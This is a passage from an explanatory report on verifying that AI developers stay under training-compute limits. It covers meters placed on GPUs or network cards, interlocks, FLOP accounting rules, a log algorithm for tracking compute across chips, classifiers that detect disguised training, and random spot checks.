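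An operator who wants to falsify the signal has to disguise the work, which slows it down, or interfere with the verifier's equipment. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that preventing interference would probably require continuous on-site monitoring. An operator might also corrupt the recordings of permitted work that the verifier uses for comparison. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) mixed 90 seconds of training into about 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold. The monitor then missed a training job hidden alongside inference, and it raised no false alarms that might have alerted the verifier. Power draw is also less private than it seems. Gargiulo and Kulp cite other researchers who used physical emissions from chips to recover the architecture of neural networks and even their weights.

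### Six places for a meter

How strong a reading is as evidence depends on who controls its path to the verifier. A cloud company's systems can meter use without new hardware, and customers do not control them. But if the verifier cannot rely on those systems, the meter has to be closer to the chip.

Software on the server that manages the accelerators is quick to install, and Nvidia already offers a version. Nvidia's December 2025 announcement, *Opt-In NVIDIA Software Enables Data Center Fleet Management*, described an optional service that customers install to send readings on usage, power, temperature and errors to an online dashboard. The software cannot change how the chips operate, and Nvidia stated that its GPUs have no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported that the service became generally available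 in May 2026, free to customers with supported chips.

The service, called Fleet Intelligence, also checks chips' integrity daily or on demand. Each chip signs measurements of its configuration, and Nvidia compares them with the expected values. According to Nvidia's release page, this works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The developer with 20,000 H100s could therefore use the dashboard but not the integrity check. Even on newer chips, the check covers only the configuration, and the usage readings still come from software that the owner installs and could remove. Nvidia built the service to help owners run their chips efficiently, and a regulator could not rely on it if the owner had something to hide.

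Trusted execution environments (TEEs) can make software records harder to fake. They are protected areas of a processor that shield code and data from the machine's operator. In April 2025, the companies EQTY Lab and Mithril Security were developing TEE-based systems to document how a model was trained. In EQTY Lab's system, keys inside the processors sign a record of the code and data that a training job loads. But Petrie and Aarne note that nothing forces the owner to use such software for every job.

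Firmware, the low-level code inside a chip's components, is harder to replace because many chips run only versions that the manufacturer has signed. Petrie and Aarne report that each Nvidia GPU has 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors, some of which run a management system with access to everything in the GPU. With Nvidia's help, a firmware update might let these processors act as a meter on chips already in service. But outsiders would struggle to confirm what proprietary firmware was doing, and an attacker with physical access can sometimes get unsigned code past the signature check at start-up.

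Replacing the network card, or network interface controller, might require less help from Nvidia. Amazon already fits its own cards in Nvidia's NVL72 racks. The card connects a server's accelerators to the rest of the cluster, and recent versions can encrypt traffic and run their own programs. Petrie and Aarne consider it a strong candidate for a flexHEG meter because it handles traffic between servers and can read the accelerators' memory. They acknowledge that large cloud companies already have their own network security systems, which would be costly to replace.

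The network card does not carry traffic between chips in the same server, which uses a faster connection called NVLink. This gap hardly matters for the developer's promise, because one server with eight H100s would need about 1,000 years at 40 per cent utilisation to reach 10^26 FLOP. Any run near that limit has to use many servers and send data through their network cards. But the same server would take only 36 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which Scher and colleagues would require approval. A meter that relied only on the card's traffic would therefore work better for high thresholds than for low ones.

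A separate guarantee processor could plug into a spare slot in the server or sit next to the accelerator. It only has to collect measurements, apply the rule and sign the result, so it can be much simpler than an accelerator, and its designers could publish every detail without revealing Nvidia's trade secrets. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be powerful enough to recheck the work of one of the 192 processing blocks on a Blackwell chip, which would take about half a per cent of that chip's computing power. To guard against a corrupt factory, a device could carry guarantee processors from three manufacturers and act on the majority result. An owner could disconnect an add-on more easily than a built-in circuit, so the add-on would need a protective enclosure.

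Circuits on the accelerator offer the best access to its signals and are the hardest to remove. Nobody could divert chips from the factory before the meter was added, because the meter would be part of the chip. One design that Ansari describes would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, taking up less than 1 per cent of an H100's area. Each block would track how much use the owner had left. An attacker would have to defeat many of them, but each would be exposed on the chip's surface, and no single protected boundary would surround them all. For cooperative cloud companies, Ansari suggests adapting the existing counters in the near term and reserving enclosed guarantee processors for cases that need stronger assurance.

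### The interlock design

An interlock is a component on the only path by which data and instructions reach the accelerator. It lets the guarantee processor inspect this traffic and block it if the rule requires. If a plug-in device reads the accelerator's counters instead, its readings are reliable only if the circuits and software that produce the counts can be trusted. With an interlock, the guarantee processor can work from the accelerator's inputs and outputs.

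Suppose the developer declares that a chip will multiply two particular matrices. The guarantee processor has access to both matrices and the result, and can recalculate a randomly chosen part of the result. If the chip had done some other job, its answer would probably be wrong. This check does not depend on how the chip performs the multiplication. According to Petrie and Aarne, this would make the design easier to adapt to new accelerators and reduce the information that chip companies would have to share. The chip might still do undeclared work as well, but to contribute to a large training run it would have to exchange results with other chips, and those results would also pass through the interlock.

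Encryption extends the check from one chip to the whole cluster. Before a job starts, the operator declares which chips will send data to which others. Each chip's guarantee processor then creates a key for encrypting that chip's outgoing data and sends the key, itself encrypted, only to the declared recipients. No other chip can read the data, so the cluster can use only the declared layout. A regulator could also limit the number of chips in a cluster by requiring guarantee processors to get its approval before exchanging keys. But an attacker who took over one chip's guarantee processor could read and forge data from every chip that had shared a key with it.

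The position of the interlock determines how much data it must handle. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its memory, 0.9 terabytes with other chips over NVLink and 0.128 terabytes over PCIe, the standard connection that leads to the wider network. An interlock near the processor core would miss less, but it would have to be faster and might need a redesign for each new chip generation. A simpler version would read the passing data and leave the encryption to other hardware. Ansari notes that nobody has yet published work on how much performance a chip would lose if all its traffic had to pass through a guarantee processor.

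Hardware prototypes have so far not tested whether an interlock can keep up with an H100. Petrie and Aarne mention an existing flexHEG prototype, but it takes high-resolution power measurements from outside the accelerator. It could show whether a small external device can collect useful evidence.

### Cost and delay

Petrie and Aarne give a rough estimate of the cost of encryption, expressed as a share of the H100's own computing power. They assume 75 simple operations for each byte and a peak of 1.98 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second:

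share of computing power = bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15)

| Traffic to encrypt | Bytes per second | Share of an H100 |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe | 128 billion | About 0.5% |
| NVLink | 900 billion | About 3% |
| Memory | 3,000 billion | About 11% |

For the developer with 20,000 chips, 3 per cent equals the work of about 600 H100s. Dedicated encryption circuits could reduce this load, and many network cards and storage drives already have them, though most handle less data. The interlock could also authenticate just a random sample of the traffic, which would take a small fraction of the computing.

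Whether developers would accept the expense depends on what they get in return. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that the limit is a cost increase of 1 to 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent if regulation required the system and 20 per cent if it had high-level support. If lost computing power counts as a cost, encrypting PCIe traffic would be acceptable in all three cases, but encrypting NVLink traffic would need at least a legal requirement and encrypting memory traffic would need high-level support.

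Delay is a bigger problem for meters built into the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne estimate that companies would need one to four years to add the circuits to all leading chip designs. They estimate that the new chips would then need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development, based on an analysis of Nvidia's installed computing power by Epoch AI, a research institute. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work in earnest. If work began in December 2026, metered chips would displace older ones in frontier development between mid-2030 and late 2034.

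The displacement estimate assumes the world's stock of AI computing power keeps growing as quickly as it has, so that older chips soon make up only a small share of it. If growth slowed, unmetered chips would remain competitive for longer. They would still work after they fell behind, so any rule with a low compute threshold would have to cover them.

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG systems ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build by 2030. That deadline helps explain their interest in network cards and other parts that owners could add to finished accelerators. Nobody can build new circuits into existing chips, so a meter for the example developer's 20,000 H100s would also have to use such parts, or firmware, software or outside instruments.

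## Counting the computation behind one model

Whichever meter the developer fits to its 20,000 H100s, someone has to convert the readings into operations and assign those operations to a model. The usual conversion multiplies chip-time by peak rate and utilisation. Suppose the developer declares that one training run occupied the whole cluster for 60 days, or 5.184 million seconds. An H100's peak in 16-bit formats is about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so at 40 per cent utilisation the run comes to:

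20,000 chips × 5,184,000 seconds × 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP

That is less than half the limit of 10^26. But a meter that records only chip-time does not measure the 40 per cent utilisation. A verifier who has to allow for full utilisation gets 1.03 × 10^26, slightly over the limit, and so cannot confirm from chip-time alone that the developer kept its promise.

No real run reaches full utilisation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives a typical range of 20 to 60 per cent for language models, which would put this run between 2.1 × 10^25 and 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A verifier who accepted 60 per cent as a maximum could conclude that the developer stayed under the limit, provided that the chips used 16-bit numbers. The verifier also needs to know the number format, because the peak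 rate doubles in 8-bit formats, and 49 per cent utilisation would then be enough to reach the limit in 60 days. Where a chip runs several jobs in different formats at once, Erben and colleagues suggest applying the peak rate of the smallest format to all of them, which may overstate the total but will not understate it.

Utilisation is also ambiguous. Erben and colleagues define it as the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) the cluster processes per second, as a share of the most it could process. This measure counts only the arithmetic that the model requires, whereas a counter on the chip registers everything the chip does. The chip's count can be much higher, because chips often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a developer that declares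 a run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25.

The discrepancy matters most when the developer wants to prove that it trained no forbidden model on any of its chips. Petrie and colleagues propose that it do this by accounting for all its computing capacity. If the verifier let the chips' counters exceed the declared work by 50%, the developer would have to explain only 1.7 × 10^26 of the 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP that the cluster performs in a year. The unexplained 8 × 10^25 FLOP would be most of the limit for a single model. The developer therefore has to include recalculation in its accounts like any other work.

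### Counting from the model and its training data

Someone who knows the model's design can estimate its training compute without looking at the chips:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

The six in the formula is the approximate number of operations per weight for each training token. When a token passes forward through the model, each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards to find how each weight should change takes about twice as many operations, or four per weight. If the developer's 60-day run trained a model with 400 billion weights on 17 trillion tokens, the formula gives 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which agrees with the hardware estimate. The same model would reach the limit after about 42 trillion tokens.

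The formula leaves out some of the work of relating each token to the others in a text, and that work grows with the length of the text. Erben and colleagues compared the formula with a detailed calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model about the size of the one in the example. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25. The difference is small because only about 5 per cent of the training used very long texts.

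A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parts, so the formula should include only the weights that the token uses. Designs that change the arithmetic itself are harder to count. Erben and colleagues discuss BitNet, which replaces most multiplications with additions on very small numbers, and suggest that the six in the formula might fall as low as 0.16. They base that figure on the energy each operation consumes, not on the number of operations, so a meter that counted additions would probably register a much smaller fall. Whoever writes a rule in FLOP has to decide whether such additions count.

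Regulators can get the model-based estimate before training starts, and it can show how much computation each phase of training used. But it requires the developer to disclose the model's size and the amount of data, which companies often keep secret. The hardware estimate requires less disclosure and works for any training technique, but it misses computation done on other companies' hardware, such as the computation used to generate training data bought from someone else's model. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method as the main one and would have developers report both.

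The two estimates often disagree. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, and they cite earlier work in which the gap reached a factor of two. Their proposed guidance takes the harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower estimate than the ordinary average is. This would favour the developer near a limit. Under a limit of 10^26, for example, estimates of 7 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^26 would have an ordinary average of 1.05 × 10^26, which is over the limit, but a harmonic mean of 9.3 × 10^25, which is under it.

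Comparing the estimates can also expose a false report, but only a crude one. Erben and colleagues would treat a more than tenfold difference as evidence of non-compliance, and they acknowledge that a developer could falsify the inputs to both calculations. They also suggest estimating chip-hours from the electricity used during training. The power company's records would be harder for the developer to falsify, although the verifier would again have to assume a utilisation. Alternatively, the verifier could estimate the computation from the finished model's performance, which improves fairly predictably with training compute. This requires no access to the developer's records, but it would overestimate the computation used by a developer with unusually efficient methods.

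### What the EU counts

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let companies use either method. In one worked example, the Commission applies the hardware formula to a model that took 370,000 H100-hours, assumes 50 per cent utilisation, and gets 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. In another, it multiplies 3.8 billion weights by 3.3 trillion tokens and by six, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The guidelines count every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers.

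The estimate has to be accurate, in the company's best judgement, to within 30 per cent of the reported figure, and the company has to document its assumptions. That margin is reasonable for deciding who must file paperwork with the Commission, but it would make the developer's promise hard to check. A model reported at 8 × 10^25 FLOP could have used as much as 1.04 × 10^26, so none of the three permitted models in the running example would be certain to comply. To be certain, the developer would have to report no more than about 7.7 × 10^25.

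Companies now have more reason to take these estimates seriously. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026.

The choice of which operations to include can change the total by more than 30 per cent. The European Commission generally counts all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, including later fine-tuning. A developer that uses a model to write private training data also has to count the computation used to write it, including for samples it throws away. The Commission leaves out several kinds of work, including experiments that produce only knowledge for the researchers.

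Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that such exclusions encourage developers to move work into uncounted categories, and would instead count nearly all the computation used in developing the final system.

| Work | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculating results to save memory | Excluded | Included |
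| Generating private training data | Included | Included |
| Training a "teacher" model | Excluded | Included |
| Abandoned experiments | Excluded | Included |
| Safety testing | Excluded | Excluded if it only reduces risk |
| Training an open model that the developer builds on | Included | Excluded, unless the developer recently released it |

The most consequential disagreement is over whether to count the training of a teacher model. In distillation, a developer trains a new model (the student) on the outputs of a more capable one (the teacher), and the student can become capable with far less training than the teacher needed. Suppose the developer trains a teacher with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and a student with 3 × 10^25. Under the EU guidance, the student's total is 3 × 10^25 plus the computation used to generate the teacher's outputs. Casper and colleagues would add the teacher's training and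 get at least 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the limit. They report that the Commission's earlier draft also counted teacher models, but that the final text excludes the teacher's training.

Researchers also disagree about whether to exempt safety work. Casper and colleagues want to avoid penalising developers for it, and would ask them for an auditable explanation of why an activity reduces risk without improving the model. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety training because techniques that make a model safer can also make it more capable.

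For combined models, the conventions can give totals that differ by a factor of ten. Erben and colleagues consider a developer who joins ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. They argue that joining models mostly reuses abilities that each already has, so they recommend counting only the largest of the ten, which gives 10^25 FLOP. They concede that a developer might use this convention to hide computation. The EU guidance counts the training of all the weights that go into a combined model, which gives 10^26 FLOP. The developer's promise covers all operations that went into the weights, so it would also require the larger figure.

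### Following the work from chip to chip

Both formulas assume that someone knows which chips worked on which model. Petrie and Aarne describe a developer that reports using 80 per cent of its data centre for inference and 20 per cent for training, when the whole site is training one model. A developer could also present several stages of one large run as unrelated runs. In the running example, three models of 8 × 10^25 FLOP each are permitted. But if the second run starts from the weights that the first produced, the resulting model has used 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The chips' counters could read the same in both cases, so the verifier needs to know whether results from the first run reached the chips that carried out the second.

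Petrie and Aarne propose that each accelerator's interlock keep track of the computation behind each model. Simply attaching a running total to every piece of data would count some operations twice when data returns to a chip that has already worked on it. In their example, one accelerator performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which performs 1,000 more and returns its own result with a total of 3,000. The first accelerator adds this to its own 2,000 and records 5,000 operations, though the two have performed only 3,000.

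In a real run the error would grow very quickly, because chips exchange results throughout training. If two chips did equal work between exchanges and added each other's totals every time, after 30 exchanges their totals would be tens of millions of times too high. The interlock therefore keeps a separate count for every chip whose work could have affected its data. The procedure has four steps:

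1. The operator switches each accelerator off for long enough to erase its memory, then switches it on again.
2. The interlock creates a new identity for the session and sets that session's counter to zero. From then on it adds the operations of its own accelerator.
3. When the accelerator sends data to another, its interlock attaches its entire log, which lists every session it knows of and a count for each.
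4. The receiving interlock adds any sessions that are new to it. If a session is already in its log, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

Switching the chip off prevents results from an earlier job from remaining in memory while the counter starts again at zero. Keeping the higher count works because a session's counter never goes down, so the higher number already includes the work behind the lower one. For each session s:

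new count(s) = the larger of own count(s) and received count(s)

The total for a piece of data is the sum of the counts in its log. With separate counts, the example with two accelerators comes out correctly:

| Event | Log on accelerator A | Log on accelerator B |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 0 |
| B performs 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
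| B sends its result back | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |

When B's result arrives, A finds its own 2,000 operations in the log and does not add them again. The total is 3,000.

If the developer saves the weights outside the cluster, the interlock can issue a signed certificate with the full log. When a second run loads those weights, the 8 × 10^25 operations recorded in the certificate count toward the new total. The developer can also combine two sets of weights that share part of their history, and the shared sessions will count only once. A verifier doesn't need to see these details, because the guarantee processors could reduce the log to a signed statement that the total is below 10^26.

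The log stays small because it records only how much computation each chip did, not the individual operations. Petrie and Aarne allow 16 bytes for a session's identity and 12 for its count, so a million sources take roughly 30 megabytes. The log for the example cluster of 20,000 chips would take about 0.6 megabytes. They estimate that a record of every operation would grow by about 10 kilobytes per second for each accelerator. At that rate, the cluster would produce about a million gigabytes over the 60-day run.

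Chip failures during training add entries, since each restart creates a new session. At the rate Erben and colleagues report for Llama 3, one failure every three hours, a 60-day run would add only about 480 entries. The other chips' logs still hold the failed chip's earlier count, so its work is still included in the total.

Petrie and Aarne consider 30 megabytes insignificant compared with the gigabytes that accelerators typically send each other. But every message carries the whole log, so the relative overhead depends on the size of the message. Adding 30 megabytes makes a one-gigabyte message 3 per cent longer and a ten-megabyte message four times as long. Petrie and Aarne suggest that in very large clusters, intermediate machines could summarise the counts for whole groups of chips.

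An accelerator may also begin sending a result before it has finished calculating it, so the log at the front of the message could miss operations that affect the end. The interlock would therefore add an allowance for further work to the count and stop the transmission if the accelerator exceeded it. Incoming data would wait until the transmission had finished. The allowance makes the count slightly too high, but the errors do not build up from one message to the next, because the receiver keeps the higher count rather than adding the two. If every chip in the example had an allowance of one second's work, the total would be too high by at most 8 × 10^18 operations, less than a ten-millionth of the limit.

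### What the log includes

The log records all work that could have influenced a result, whether or not it did. If the developer trains two unrelated models on separate halves of the cluster, a single message from the first model's half to the second's can add the first model's operations to the second model's total. Honest developers would have to keep their projects apart and restart their chips between jobs to avoid appearing to break the rules.

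Using a finished model to serve customers adds little to the count. A server that loads the model starts from the model's training total and adds its own work. Eight H100s at 40 per cent utilisation add only about 10^23 operations in a year, and servers answering different customers have little reason to exchange results, so their totals would usually stay separate. The total would rise much faster, as it should, if the developer gathered the servers' outputs to train another model. Other evidence is needed to establish whether a given chip was training or answering questions.

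The log also applies none of the conventions for excluding computation. The EU excludes recalculation, but the log would normally include it because the chip performs those operations like any others. If a teacher's outputs reach the student's chips with their log attached, the student's total includes the teacher's entire training. The algorithm is therefore closer to Casper and colleagues' approach than to the EU's, and a developer could comply under the EU's method of counting while its chips reported a violation. Whoever writes the rule would have to adopt the wider count or find a way to subtract the excluded work.

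Petrie and Aarne note that the log may miss computation on messages that a chip never sends, such as failed attempts to generate examples of reasoning for training. A chip that generates 100 samples and sends only the last passes on a count covering all 100. If it sends nothing, its computation never enters another chip's log, even though the developer has used it to find out which samples to reject. The EU guidance would count the computation behind those samples when they are part of generating private training data.

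The algorithm depends on each interlock correctly counting its own accelerator's operations, whether from the chip's counters, its instructions or its power draw. If every interlock's count were 10 per cent too low, the total would be too, however carefully the interlocks combined their logs. Petrie and Aarne offer the algorithm only as a sketch.

### Earlier results that return as outside data

Training requires data from outside the cluster, and this data arrives without a log. A developer could save the results of one run without their certificate and bring them back as ordinary training data, and the count would restart from zero. Petrie and Aarne call this FLOP "laundering". Petrie and colleagues list it among the open problems for their scheme, though they think it can probably be solved.

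One remedy is to have an auditor inspect the data. The interlock would hash all incoming data and log the hash and the amount. After examining the same data, perhaps by sampling it and checking where it came from, the auditor would sign a matching hash to confirm that people had produced the data. The system could accept small amounts without an explanation, but it would have to keep a running total.

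That allowance would have to be very small, because a model takes up much less space than its training data. At two bytes per weight, the 400-billion-weight model takes up 0.8 terabytes. Its 17 trillion training tokens, at four bytes each, take up 68 terabytes. An auditor who checked 300 randomly chosen pieces of the combined data would still have about a 97 per cent chance of finding part of the hidden model, if it was recognisable.

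Text written by a model is much harder to recognise than old weights. Erben and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell whether a dataset contains such text, let alone which model produced it. The Commission gives a similar reason for excluding publicly accessible synthetic data. An audit could therefore be fairly good at stopping a developer from reloading old weights but still miss the outputs of an undeclared teacher model.

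The other remedy is to delay outside data. An auditor would confirm only that the data's hash had existed for some minimum time, not where the data came from. An entry on a public blockchain could serve the same purpose without an auditor. The length of the delay depends on what the rule is meant to prevent. For two clusters secretly training one model together, Petrie and Aarne think even a few seconds might be enough, and the interlock could impose that delay itself by holding the data in a buffer. A five-second delay would add about 58 days to a run that exchanged results a million times, and less to a run that exchanged them less often.

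The wait between runs would have to last months to stop a developer from training one model in successive stages. Petrie and Aarne consider a system that halts every run at 10^26 FLOP and imposes a three-month delay before its results can return. They calculate that reaching 10^27 FLOP would take ten restarts and at least 30 months. But ten runs of 10^26 FLOP are enough, with nine gaps between them, so the delay comes to 27 months. Ten restarts would mean eleven runs, totaling 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP.

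The training itself adds time, depending on the size of the cluster. The developer with 20,000 chips needs almost five months for each run of 10^26 FLOP, or about 48 months for ten. With the delay, it would reach 10^27 FLOP after about 75 months. A developer with 200,000 chips would need about five months for all ten runs without the delay and about 32 months with it. The delay would therefore slow the largest developers most, relative to their speed without it.

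Even so, a delay does not enforce the developer's promise. After three months, the developer can load the old weights into the cluster without counting their earlier operations, and train them for another 10^26 FLOP. The promise covers every operation since the weights were randomly initialized, so the second run would break it on its first day. A regulator who wanted only to slow development might accept the delay. But to show that no model had ever passed 10^26 FLOP, the developer would need audited data, or logs that tracked the weights wherever they were moved.

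## Checking what kind of work the chips did

Suppose the developer with 20,000 chips declares that, over a calendar year, it spent 80 per cent of its computing on answering customers and 20 per cent on training. At 40 per cent utilisation, the training share comes to about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the limit. If the whole site was instead training one model from January onwards, that model received 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the developer broke its promise before the end of May. The total number of operations is the same in both cases. An interlock could record which chips had pooled their results, but nobody has yet shown one working on an H100, so the verifier needs other evidence of what the chips were doing.

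Baker and colleagues split the problem into checking that declared jobs were what the developer claims and checking that none went undeclared. Classifiers, which infer the type of work from measurements such as power draw, can look for undeclared training without the developer's records. Reruns and lists of operations can confirm a declared job in detail, but they cannot reveal a job the developer left out.

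### Recognising training from measurements

Inference needs only a forward pass through the model, while training adds a backward pass, which takes more computation and works out how to change the weights. Rahman and Tajdari note that training therefore uses about three times as much energy per token as inference, and that an operator can spread this energy use out but cannot avoid it. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the weight update was the easiest part of training to recognise. The update probably keeps the memory busy while the arithmetic units wait, so the chip's current dips briefly.

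A classifier learns such patterns from labelled examples. Ansari reports that classifiers trained on data from the MIT Supercloud, a research cluster, identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. In the experiments behind that figure, a classifier was given a minute of readings from seven sensors, including power, temperature and memory use, and had to name the variant of neural network being trained. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) published the records of 3,430 labelled jobs, covering 26 variants from ten families of network. The jobs ran on Nvidia V100 chips, two generations older than the H100. Every job was a training run, so the experiments did not test whether a classifier could tell training from other work.

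Tang and colleagues' best classifier was right 93 per cent of the time on readings from the middle of a job, but only 83 per cent on the first minute, perhaps because all jobs look alike while they load their data. *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (2022) raised the best result on the Supercloud data to more than 95 per cent a few months later. The labelled jobs included no inference or weather simulations, so the 95 per cent measures how well a classifier can tell one kind of training from another. Nobody had tried to disguise the jobs.

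Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested classifiers against deliberate disguise. Several researchers have since done so. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, 421 of them disguised, and took turns improving the disguises and the classifier. When they trained a classifier on eight of the chip models and tested it on the ninth, it labelled more than 99 per cent of undisguised work correctly. Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 recordings of ordinary work on one H200, then 680 of disguised training.

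Neither method suits a verifier who is only allowed to meter the whole building. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) look for a rhythm in the site's power, which rises and falls roughly once a second as the cluster's chips compute together and then exchange results. The rhythm drifts as parts of the cluster heat up or slow down, so a search for one fixed frequency soon loses it. They follow the drift with a tracking method from sonar, which needs only two power readings a second. However, their power traces are simulated, and they had to devise the inference part of the simulation themselves.

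| Study | Measurement | Main result | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine readings from the chip | 98.2% accuracy across all runs | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current into one chip | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and other work | 48–88% detected; at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a whole site | At least 96% of training detected, with 1% false alarms | 27% of five-minute periods detected; 87% of runs within a day |

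The last column covers disguises that the classifier or tracker had not learned from. Once Rahman and Tajdari added a disguise to the training examples, their classifier caught it every time. A verifier would therefore want a large collection of known disguises to train on, and a developer trying to hide its work would want to invent a new one.

Disguising training also makes it take longer. Gargiulo and Kulp tried disguises that slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. The disguise that worked best against the site-level tracker did not slow the chips, but in a small experiment the model needed 93 per cent more computation to learn as much. On the example cluster, a training run that normally needs 10^26 FLOP would then take about nine months instead of five. Large runs may also be harder to hide than small ones, because the chips must exchange so much data. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least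 99.6 per cent of disguised training that used several chips, though they never used more than eight at once.

### Why most flagged jobs may be innocent

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if large training runs are rare. Suppose they make up 1 per cent of the jobs at a cloud company, and a classifier misses 5 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everything else. Out of 10,000 jobs:

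| | Jobs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | 100 | 95 |
| Other work | 9,900 | 495 |
| Total | 10,000 | 590 |

Of the 590 flagged jobs, 95 are large training runs, or about 16 per cent. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier does better, catching 98.9 per cent of training and wrongly flagging 3.06 per cent of other work. They measured those rates on 30-second stretches of readings, not whole jobs. If the same rates held for whole jobs, about 25 per cent of the flagged jobs would be large training runs.

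A second check on the flagged jobs, also with 5 per cent error rates, would raise the share from 16 to 78 per cent if its errors were independent of the first check's. That independence is hard to achieve. Kimpson and colleagues warn that some genuine inference may have a training-like rhythm, such as a bulk evaluation that runs one batch after another through a model. Such a job could trigger the alarm every time the verifier checked it, and other methods that rely on the same rhythm would probably make the same mistake. The cloud company would have to ask the customer what the job was.

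Kimpson's monitor learns the power signature of the work that the developer has declared and raises an alarm at anything else, so it doesn't need to recognise training. On one H200, it detected all 188 periods of training that he had hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That is a good result for one chip, but if the false alarm rate held for a probe on each of the developer's 20,000 chips, the verifier would get more than 2,000 false alarms an hour. It would therefore have to combine evidence from many chips before sending an inspector.

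An alarm from this monitor means only that the work was undeclared. A physics simulation that the developer forgot to mention would set it off, just as secret training would. The verifier must also record every kind of permitted work beforehand, over several days. When Kimpson left the processing of prompts out of the recordings, the monitor flagged all of it. In a separate test, with recordings from a single day, the monitor flagged 29 per cent of the same work on other days. He used one small model, with 168 million weights. A developer that served dozens of models would need a much larger set of recordings, and nobody has tested the method with one.

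### Rerunning parts of a declared job

Shavit's snapshots of the weights in each chip's memory also depend on the developer declaring its jobs, but they give the inspector something more specific to compare. The inspector picks some chips and times at random, and the developer has to show which declared job, and which point in it, produces the hash of each snapshot. For some training jobs, the inspector also loads one saved set of weights, repeats the training on the declared data, and checks that the result matches the next saved set.

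A chip that serves customers should hold part of a finished model, and the model's weights should stay the same from one snapshot to the next. If the whole site were training one model, almost every snapshot from the chips declared as inference chips would contradict the declaration.

Smaller violations take more checks to find. Suppose a hidden run uses 1 per cent of the chips, or 200 out of 20,000. The chance that a random check misses it is 0.99, so the chance that 300 checks all miss it is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. This gives the inspector about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of the 200. The total number of chips barely affects the result, so 300 checks would also be enough for a cluster ten times the size if the hidden run used the same share of it.

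But 200 chips would need 40 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. To pass the limit within a year, a developer would have to divert 40 per cent of the cluster's work, which would be much easier to detect. The table gives the number of checks, made on random chips at random times during the year, needed for a 95 per cent chance of sampling a hidden run.

| Size of hidden run | Share of the cluster's year | Random checks needed |
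|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 40% | 6 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 4% | 74 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.4% | 748 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 0.004% | About 75,000 |

These figures assume that the inspector recognises hidden work whenever a check lands on it. If the developer could explain away half of the suspicious snapshots, the inspector would need about twice as many checks for the smaller runs. The developer must also be unable to predict which chips will be checked and when, or it could remove the evidence beforehand.

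Repeating the training takes much more computing than comparing hashes. If the developer saved the model's weights every ten minutes during a 60-day run, the run would have 8,640 segments. Rerunning 30 of them would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing a developer that had misreported a tenth of the run. The reruns would take five hours on the full cluster, or about three weeks on 200 similar chips. For a model with 400 billion weights, the saved copies would fill nearly 7,000 terabytes, and an exact rerun would need further data about the state of the training. Saving less often would reduce the storage but make each rerun longer.

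Baker and colleagues suggest doing the rerun on small clusters that both sides can physically secure, since the developer could fake the result on its own machines and the inspector could copy the model on theirs. Even an honest rerun may not match the original exactly, because chips round their results and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. These differences grow over many training steps, so the inspector has to accept results that are close, and a dishonest developer may try to exploit that margin. According to Baker and colleagues, detecting code and data designed to fool partial reruns is an open research problem.

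### Declaring every operation

In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose that hardware make such checks automatically, so that auditors don't need to see the model. The developer could give the hardware a compute graph, which lists every operation in a job, the data it uses and where the result goes. For example, chip 402 might be listed as multiplying two particular matrices and sending the product to chip 403. The guarantee processor next to chip 402 could then make the interlock's spot check.

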